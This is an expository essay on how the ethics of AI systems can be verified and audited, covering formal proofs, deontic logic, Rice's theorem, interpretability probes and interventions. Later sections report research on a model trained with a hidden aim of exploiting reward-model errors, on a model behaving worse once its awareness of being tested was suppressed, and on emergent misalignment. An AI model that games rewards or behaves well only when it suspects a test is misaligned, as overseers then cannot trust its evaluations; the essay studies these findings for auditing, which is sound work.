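A proof can cover people who resemble one individual, or everyone the network could assess. Both kinds of proof have to compare two runs of the same network, which the competition's standard format could not express until a new version came out in 2026. As *Correct-By-Construction* points out, verification does not itself make an unfair network fairer. The property also has a known weakness, which is that a lender's network satisfies it by ignoring race, even if the network uses postcodes that nearly always reveal race.

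A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. The competition therefore deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Rounding is another source of error, because many tools reason about exact numbers while the computer that runs the network rounds them. An AI coding assistant, Claude Code, wrote most of the second-place tool over two months. That result shows that a tool written this way can be effective, but an error in its code could still produce a false proof.

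### The house that would not evacuate

In aviation, engineers can often state a requirement in numbers. Ethical requirements are harder to state, because people disagree about dilemmas. A common response is to ask the people affected what they value, write their priorities into the system as explicit rules, and have them approve the result. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that this process does not guarantee correct behaviour, using the example of a smart home they helped to develop.

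The home's software followed the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. The principle permits an action with bad consequences only if nobody intends them, they are not the means to a good consequence, and the good outweighs the bad. The developers gave a value of −1 to the lights being on, because lights use resources, and 10 to people being safe. If there was a fire at night, they expected the house to turn on the lights and start an evacuation, for a total value of 9.

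The software rejected this plan. People could leave only if they could see, and they could see only if the lights were on. The lights being on had a negative value, so a bad consequence was the means to a good one, which the principle forbids. Each rule and value looked reasonable by itself, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved them without noticing the problem. The system's developers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect of the evacuation instead of a means to it.

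They divide verifiable ethical properties into two categories. The first concerns whether the software correctly carries out the chosen ethical theory, for example by always selecting the option that the theory ranks as least unethical. The second concerns whether the developers chose the right rules, which they check against scenarios with an agreed answer. For the smart home, one such property is that it always evacuates people in a fire, day or night.

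An experiment with a robot illustrates the first category. The robot could intercept a person walking towards danger, and a small program called a governor ranked its possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids harming people or letting them come to harm, the second requires obedience, and the third requires the robot to protect itself. The researchers used model checking, which explores every possible run of a system. For each pair of tasks, they allowed the first to be better, the second to be better, or neither, and they checked every combination for two or three tasks. They found that whenever the governor chose a task that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or second. This proved that the governor followed Asimov's laws, but not that a robot should follow them.

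The second category includes a test of an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. The possible landing sites were a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty road and an empty field. Model checking covered every combination of available sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would choose the road only if no empty field was available. This is good evidence that the ranking gives the intended answers in that scenario, but it doesn't show what the ranking would do in other scenarios.

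### Obligations in symbols

Deontic logic, a more general language for ethical requirements, adds symbols for obligation (O) and permission (P) to ordinary logic. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) combines these with symbols for time, such as □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". Priya and Rao used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to check five properties of a loan system and five of COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

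In slightly simplified notation, one of the loan properties is

for all i and j: O(S(i, j) → (A(i) ↔ A(j))).

S(i, j) means that applicants i and j have similar credit scores and incomes, and A(i) means that the system approves i's loan. The formula requires the same decision for similar applicants. The loan data did not satisfy it, and Priya and Rao report that decisions differed by gender. But almost any system with a cut-off would also violate the formula. If the minimum income is $30,000 and incomes within $1,000 of each other count as similar, an applicant earning $29,900 and another earning $30,100 are enough to violate it, whatever their gender.

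The loan system satisfied three of the five properties and COMPAS satisfied two, so Priya and Rao conclude that neither example is ethical. They checked recorded decisions in example datasets, not the weights of a model, so their proofs do not cover applicants or defendants outside the data. They present the results as illustrations, not as claims about systems in use.

Several formulas do not express the requirements they stand for. One is meant to ensure that the loan system gives every applicant a decision, but it requires only that the system "approves or does not approve" the loan, which is true even if the system never replies. Another requires that rejected applicants may eventually appeal, but the published algorithm sets the appeal condition to true for everyone the system rejects, without checking whether the lender offers appeals.

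The formula against using gender has a worse problem. Let W(i) mean that applicant i is a woman. The formula is

for all i: ¬P(W(i) → A(i)).

The statement "if i is a woman, the system approves i" is false only when i is a woman and the system rejects her. The formula forbids this statement, so read literally it requires every applicant to be a woman whose loan the system rejects. The data failed this property, but that is not evidence of discrimination. The corresponding formula for COMPAS has the same form and fault.

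Axioms can fail in the same way. Two of Priya and Rao's axioms are that a system is ethical if an external program explains its decisions, and that an ethical system is always fair. It follows logically that attaching an explanation program to any system makes it always fair.

These faults do not count against deontic logic. A better formula would compare each applicant with an otherwise identical applicant of another gender, as individual fairness does. Writing requirements in symbols also lets other people find such mistakes. But a theorem prover checks only the formula it receives, so it cannot detect that the author meant something else.

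### A verified checker for a learned component

Because it is hard to prove things about large networks, engineers can put the ethical decision in a small program and prove something about that program alone. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a design in which other components propose actions and mark which principles each one would break, such as "do no harm" or "do not damage property". A rule-based program then chooses the least unethical action under a fixed ranking of the principles. The robot's governor and the uncrewed aircraft both work this way.

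The proof covers the aircraft's choice but assumes the marks are correct. If a learned vision system mistakes a crowded field for an empty one, the aircraft may land on people, and the theorem about its choices will still be true. Engineers must test the vision system to estimate how often it makes this mistake, so the guarantee for the whole aircraft is statistical. Charisi and colleagues accept that complete formal verification is probably unrealistic for complex systems, and recommend telling users and regulators exactly which parts have been verified.

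A checker can give a stronger guarantee if it does not depend on a learned judgement. For example, a hospital's assistant might be able to send email only through a program that blocks any message containing a patient number. Engineers could then prove that the assistant never emails a patient number in readable form, whatever the language model writes. But the program would not stop the assistant from describing a patient so precisely that a neighbour could recognise her. Blocking such descriptions requires a judgement about meaning, which would probably have to come from another learned model.

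Blocking an action can also cause harm, as the smart home's refusal to act would have in a fire. Engineers must therefore also prove that the system acts when it should, as Dennis and Fisher tried to do for evacuations.

Some proposals give learning a larger role. Charisi and colleagues suggest using a fixed policy for decisions that could lead to someone's death, while the system learns from its owner how to respect their autonomy. This works only if the system can tell the two kinds of decision apart. If an elderly owner refuses medicine, for instance, the decision may affect both her life and her autonomy. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system could learn its users' values, store them as explicit rules, and check them against standard scenarios whenever the rules change. It could then warn someone if a user's preferences conflicted with ordinary ethical standards.

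### Does Rice's theorem rule out proof?

A more fundamental objection is that no computer can decide whether a program behaves ethically. It relies on Rice's theorem, by which no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none does.

No program can always tell whether another program will ever print "torture is acceptable". If a checker could, it could also tell whether any given program Q finishes. Q can be built into a new program that runs Q without printing anything and then prints that sentence. The new program prints the sentence if and only if Q finishes, so checking the new program would settle whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every Q.

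The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about individual programs. For example, a program that only prints "hello" never endorses torture. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that, because of the theorem, a verification tool must need human help, handle only some kinds of program, or fail to prove some true properties. Astrée, a tool used for aircraft software, fails to prove some true properties, but it can check programs of a few million lines for certain errors with very few false alarms.

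A trained network with fixed weights is also a very restricted program, which performs a fixed number of steps for each input and always finishes. If the inputs come from a bounded set and the computer stores them with limited precision, there are finitely many of them. Any property that someone can test on a single output is then decidable in principle by checking every input. This would be impractical for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

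Rice's theorem becomes more relevant when an assistant writes and runs programs, because a checker may then have to judge any program. The checker can remain sound by rejecting every program it cannot prove harmless, but it will then reject some harmless programs too.

### From programs to moral language

Stenseke extends the argument from programs to moral words. He imagines a "moral language" as the set of descriptions of computing machines that accept at most three strings of symbols. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide which descriptions belong to it. He then draws what he calls an analogous, sceptical conclusion that there can never be a decidable moral language as long as people disagree about what moral terms mean.

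The conclusion does not follow, because disagreement and undecidability are different problems. One person may call people tall from 180 centimetres and another from 190, but once they choose a definition, they can settle each case by measuring. Similarly, two hospitals might define "breach of confidence" differently and each have a rule that a computer can apply. Neither Rice's theorem nor any other theorem about computation would determine which definition they should adopt.

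Stenseke presents this scepticism as one option among several. He says that if moral terms have definite meanings that someone can write down, they need not add any complexity beyond that of the logic used to express them. Another option is that the meaning of moral words is their use in social life, where some misunderstanding is normal. He also discusses "thick" concepts such as generosity, which both describe and evaluate conduct. Such concepts are a more serious obstacle to verification than Rice's theorem, because an engineer who reduces generosity to an amount of money given has probably left out much of what people admire in it.

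### Decidable but too slow

Even a decidable question can take too long to answer. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar. Someone who wants the best salad from 30 ingredients, when some spoil the taste of others, has 1,073,741,823 combinations to consider. Considering them all at one per second would take 34 years. A utilitarian machine that must find the best combination of 30 actions faces the same difficulty if the actions affect one another's results.

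Reasoning about moral rules can also take a lot of computation. Stenseke surveys known results for several logics that express such rules. For each logic, the table covers the general problem of deciding whether a set of statements is consistent, or a closely related problem.

| Logic | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Many logics of obligation based on possible worlds | PSPACE-complete: every known method can take exponential time |
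| Dynamic logic, for reasoning about sequences of actions | EXPTIME-complete: exponential time is unavoidable |
| Part of a logic of agency, used to express what agents ought to bring about | Undecidable |
| Input/output logic, which derives obligations from facts | At least NP-hard |
| A restricted logic of obligations with exceptions | Manageable, but able to express only simple statements |

Richer moral languages therefore tend to need more computation, which supports Stenseke's claim that no machine can apply every ethical theory perfectly in every case. The results are weaker evidence about any particular machine, because they describe how much the computation can grow in the worst case as problems get larger, and the robot's governor had only two or three tasks to compare. Checking a given system against a short formula can also be much easier than deciding whether an arbitrary set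 of rules is consistent. Stenseke notes that dynamic logic remains useful for verifying programs, despite its place in the table.

The amount of computation needed also depends on what a moral theory requires. A machine that has to find the best possible plan may have to search through exponentially many, while one that only has to avoid sending a patient's records to a stranger can check plans one at a time and stop at the first that passes.

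## What can looking inside a model add?

Two models might excuse the same broken promises in every test, one because there was an emergency and the other because the description mentions a hospital. An auditor who sees only the outputs needs a case where the two rules give different answers, and may not think of one. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs, could reveal the difference directly. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether people need this knowledge before relying on a model for serious decisions. So far, researchers can provide only part of this knowledge for large models.

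### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such decisions should rest on models that people can understand without a separate explanation. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending using more than 130 factors. A model of three if-then rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. Rudin thinks simple models often match complex ones when the data come as a table of meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

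Simple models also make mistakes rarer and easier to notice. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 2% for a form with two entries.

Many developers instead keep the complicated model and use a second, simpler one to explain its outputs. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes LIME, a leading program of this kind. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, LIME fits a weighted sum of features that gives the same answer for that applicant, and the weights serve as the explanation. Those weights may be wrong for the next applicant, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following it elsewhere. Suppose a model counts enjoyment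 in favour of harmless actions and against cruel ones. Such explanations could show that enjoyment makes one action better and another worse, without showing that the effect depends on whether the action is harmless or cruel.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. If so, the formula would reflect a real correlation between race and COMPAS's predictions, but not how COMPAS calculates them.

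The main difficulty with Rudin's proposal is that an equally good simple model may not exist. Babic and his co-authors think this is a particular concern for large models trained on text or images. In Rudin's examples, somebody has already recorded each person's age and past crimes. But another model would have to recognise promises and emergencies in a manager's email before three readable rules about them could apply, and that model would be hard to read. Her argument is therefore strong for a system that ranks kidney patients by a few recorded features, but much weaker for a chatbot.

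### Reliability without understanding

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in believing an algorithm's results even if nobody can follow its calculations. Their view, computational reliabilism, requires only that the algorithm give trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this can come from comparison with known answers and experimental data, checks that a result is not an artefact of the model, past successes and failures, and expert judgement. The standard therefore requires more than accuracy on a test. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It would fail however well it scored, because experts know that faces are not a reliable sign of criminality.

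Doctors rely on many drugs that they don't fully understand, such as paracetamol, which they have used for decades to relieve pain. Babic and colleagues point out that people trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Insisting that a model be explainable can also do harm if it means choosing a less accurate one that misses more diseases.

Durán and Jongsma add that an explanation only replaces the problem of trusting the model with the problem of trusting the explanation. If a second program produces a diagram of how a skin cancer detector reached its diagnosis, a doctor who relies on the diagram needs a reason to believe that it describes the detector correctly, and the second program may be just as hard to follow as the detector. This objection applies to LIME, but not to Rudin's three rules, because those rules are the model itself.

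Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that the comparison with drugs is imperfect. Aspirin works the same way every year, whereas a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine an algorithm that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may then overdiagnose serious cancer there, and patients may have unnecessary operations. Doctors would find this hard to notice, since a surgeon who removes a harmless tumour never learns that it was harmless. If doctors knew the algorithm used patients' addresses, they would have a reason to check it when the factory closed.

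An accurate system may also fail to improve people's decisions. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. Common explanation methods have brought little or no improvement in such experiments. Explanations designed to make a particular system's answers easier to check have done better, but only a few studies have tested them.

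Moral decisions raise a more basic problem for reliabilism. Researchers can count how many patients recover in a drug trial, but developers can usually check a moral verdict only against other people's verdicts, which may be wrong. Durán and Jongsma accept a related limit, that even a trustworthy prediction does not settle what a doctor should do. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, two doctors who both put safety first may act differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other may wait for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects.

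### Are people owed reasons?

Some philosophers argue that accuracy cannot justify a decision about someone's vital interests, because that person is owed reasons. *Explainability, public reason, and medical artificial intelligence* calls this the "political response" to doubts about explanation, and describes it as a claim about legitimacy. Buijsman collects several versions of the argument, in which reasons allow people to present their case, plan their lives and challenge mistakes. Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others need proper authority, which good outcomes alone do not provide.

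A hospital's model might rank a patient low for a transplant because her record wrongly lists her as a smoker. If she learns the reason, she can correct the record. A patient whose record is accurate could instead dispute the reasoning, for instance by arguing that a habit she gave up ten years ago should no longer count. A certificate showing that the model is right 95% of the time would not help either patient challenge her ranking.

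People often can't explain their own decisions accurately either, so this position may demand more of machines than of doctors. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that people and AI systems are not equally opaque, because the reasons people give can regulate what they do afterwards. A doctor who tells a patient that his smoking counted against him is under some pressure to treat the next smoker the same way. An explanation that a separate program attaches to a model's output doesn't influence the model's later outputs in this way.

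Even if people are owed reasons, they may not be owed an account of the model's internal workings. Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, from normative reasons, which justify the action. A US appeals court usually asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the judge made legal errors, not what moved the judge. Similarly, they argue, people can trust a reliable model for allocating organs if someone can justify how it distributes benefits and harms. *No right to an explanation* goes further, arguing that people in most cases have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision.

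Babic and colleagues also describe a transparent system that nobody should trust. It allocates organs by fair and simple criteria, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Understanding the system would reduce trust in it, so understanding is not enough for trust. But the example also shows why reading a model is useful, since someone who looked only at the allocations might need a great many cases to discover the rule about cars.

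A justification for one decision also gives little assurance about the next. Suppose a model ranks the sickest patient first because of her postcode. The hospital can truthfully say that she had the greatest need, but the same model may rank the next patient wrongly. The model has shown moral performance without moral competence, so an auditor has reason to look for the actual basis of a decision even if the patient has no right to know it.

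Buijsman proposes to avoid the problem by using opaque models for tasks further from the final decision, so that the human does more than check the output. For example, a model could search a patient's records for an overlooked test result, and the doctor would then make and explain the decision. This would satisfy much of the demand for reasons, but it does not help with a chatbot that answers moral questions by itself.

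### What a probe measures

The most common way to look for a concept inside a large model is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The activations are the numbers that the network's units produce while it processes a text. To look for cruelty, a researcher could take these steps:

1. Collect descriptions of actions and label each one "cruel" or "not cruel".
2. Run the model on every description and record the activations at one layer, which might be 4,000 numbers for each text.
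3. Fit a logistic regression to part of this collection, leaving the language model itself unchanged. If **a** is the list of activations, the probe finds a list of weights **w** and a constant b so that 1/(1 + exp(−(**w** · **a** + b))) is close to 1 for cruel actions and close to 0 for others.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on descriptions it has not seen.

High accuracy in the last step shows that a simple formula can predict the label from information in the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. Suppose a model has two hidden units. Unit h₁ is 1 if the action is cruel, and unit h₂ is 1 if the description contains the word "hurt". The model calls an action wrong if its score, 3h₂ − 1, which doesn't depend on h₁, is above zero.

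| Description | h₁ (cruel) | h₂ ("hurt") | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurting a cat for fun | 1 | 1 | 2 | Wrong |
| Stroking a cat | 0 | 0 | −1 | Acceptable |
| Starving a cat for fun | 1 | 0 | −1 | Acceptable |

A probe can read cruelty perfectly from h₁, but the formula for the score does not include h₁, so this information does not affect the model's verdicts. If nearly all the cruel actions in a test use the word "hurt", the verdicts will still look accurate.

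### Random labels and interventions

A probe may also succeed by learning something that the model never represented as a concept. A probe that reads 4,000 activations can usually fit any labels on 4,000 texts, so its accuracy on its training examples means very little. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a stricter check called a control task. In a version for moral concepts, the researcher labels each verb by tossing a coin and keeps that label in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by memorising the verbs.

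The researcher then compares the two scores. If a probe for cruelty scores 94% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success may come from memorising verbs. If it scores 94% and 55%, the activations probably make something related to cruelty easy to read, though this may still be a cue such as violent vocabulary. Pairs of descriptions that share their vocabulary but differ in cruelty can help rule this out. None of these checks shows that the model uses the information the probe detects.

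To find that out, researchers change the representation and observe the output. Let **v** be the direction that the probe found, scaled to have length 1. The researcher can remove whatever the activations contain along that direction,

**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **v**)**v**,

or add more of it,

**a**′ = **a** + α**v**,

where α sets the strength. The model then continues its calculation from the changed activations. In the invented model, removing h₁ changes no verdict, while removing h₂ changes the verdict on hurting the cat. The comparison exposes the rule that the probe missed.

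Interventions need controls as well. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers should try changes of the same size in random directions. If removing a direction has no effect, the model may still have the same information elsewhere. If adding a direction makes the model condemn more actions, the direction might represent disapproval, danger or the word "wrong".

A convincing test would check which verdicts change, as well as whether any do. Suppose a researcher believes that a direction in the model's activations represents the owner's consent. Adding that direction should change the verdict on taking a neighbour's bicycle from "wrong" to "acceptable", but it should not change the verdict on dropping litter in a park, which doesn't depend on the bicycle owner's consent.

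### The moral direction

*Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases …* (2022), by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, was an early and influential search for moral concepts inside language models. They studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers, without training it to make moral judgements. They collected these lists for various actions and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the lists varied most, which they called the "moral direction". Actions that people approve of tended to lie towards one end and actions they condemn towards the other, so an action's position served as a moral score.

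They also used the score to make another model, GPT-2, produce less toxic text. As GPT-2 wrote, a filter removed possible next words that would give the text a low score. This showed that the score was useful, but not that GPT-2 contained or used the moral direction, because the filter worked outside GPT-2. Words for wrong actions are also often unpleasant, so a direction that separates "murder" from "help" may partly measure pleasantness rather than morality.

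More recent experiments have changed a model's internal representations. The clearest case involves the persona patterns behind emergent misalignment. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning prevented the misalignment, and adding them to a model that had not undergone the harmful fine-tuning produced it. Such effects are much better evidence of causation than any probe's accuracy.

However, these patterns seem to control what sort of character the model imitates, which is different from judging an action. A model acting as a villain might still classify its advice as harmful, just as an actor knows that the murderer he plays is doing wrong. The experiments therefore support the claim that models have internal representations that affect whether they behave well, but they don't show that a model reaches its moral verdicts by representing and weighing considerations such as consent or cruelty.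 Buijsman also warns that changing part of a network does not always have the intended effect, because its parts interact in many ways.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Inspection is most valuable if it can find something that ordinary testing misses. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a model to have a hidden aim. They taught it about supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

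Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three discovered it. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. Researchers work out what each pattern represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The team that failed could only question the model and read its replies.

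The result is good evidence that access to more than a model's replies can help auditors. It doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data. They also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary commercial model doesn't know whether it has a hidden aim and may mistake a harmless pattern for evidence of one.

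Inspection can also help auditors check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In its 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described suppressing internal representations related to being tested, after which some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. An auditor who had only counted the model's good answers would have overestimated how well it behaves when it does not suspect a test. To use inspection this way, an auditor must be able to find and change the relevant representation, but doesn't need a complete account of the model.

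### Thoughts that a model could put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a method called the Jacobian lens to find representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They call these representations the "J-space". A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The "global workspace" of the title comes from a neuroscience theory about the small part of brain activity that people can report and use in deliberate reasoning.

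In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations, but experiments indicated that they help cause the model's performance on such tasks. When researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on an open model.

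This could help auditors check the reasons a model gives. Suppose a model advises a hospital not to operate and explains that the patient refused consent. If "consent" is active in the J-space before the model answers, and replacing it with "cost" changes the advice, the stated reason probably played a part. If "cost" is active instead, and changing "consent" makes no difference, the explanation is probably a rationalisation. The published findings on France make such a test plausible, but they are not about moral reasons.

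The same findings limit what an auditor could conclude from finding nothing in the J-space. Most of what Claude does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space, and a quick moral verdict might not involve it either. Even if nothing about a patient's race appears there, race may still influence the answer through processes the method doesn't read. Because the method finds concepts a model could name, it may also miss a harmful tendency that has no convenient word.

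### Clues and clean results

Even an incomplete inspection can make testing far more efficient. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request mentions a certain kind of legal document, which happens once in 10,000 requests. A random test of 3,000 requests has only a 26% chance of including one. An auditor who notices unusual activity inside the model when it processes such documents can write 20 requests that mention them and find the fault in an afternoon. The auditor can follow up on this activity even if it is inconclusive, because the test can confirm or reject the suspicion.

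A clean inspection is much harder to interpret, because its value depends on how often the method finds a harmful mechanism when there is one. If 100 of every 1,000 models contain a harmful mechanism, and inspectors find 70 of these and never raise a false alarm, then 30 of the 930 models that pass are harmful, or about 3%. If inspectors find only 20 of the 100, about 8% of the models that pass are harmful, which is not much lower than the 10% before the inspection.

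Nobody has a good estimate of that rate for mechanisms that arise by accident in ordinary training. Researchers can plant hidden aims in models and count how many auditors find, as Marks and colleagues began to do. But even if auditors found ten out of ten, the 95% upper limit on the share they miss would be 26%, and that limit would apply only to aims like the planted ones. A proof about a small network can rule out a stated failure on every input in a given set. Inspection of a large model can give strong evidence that a particular mechanism causes a particular output, but it cannot yet show that no harmful mechanism exists.
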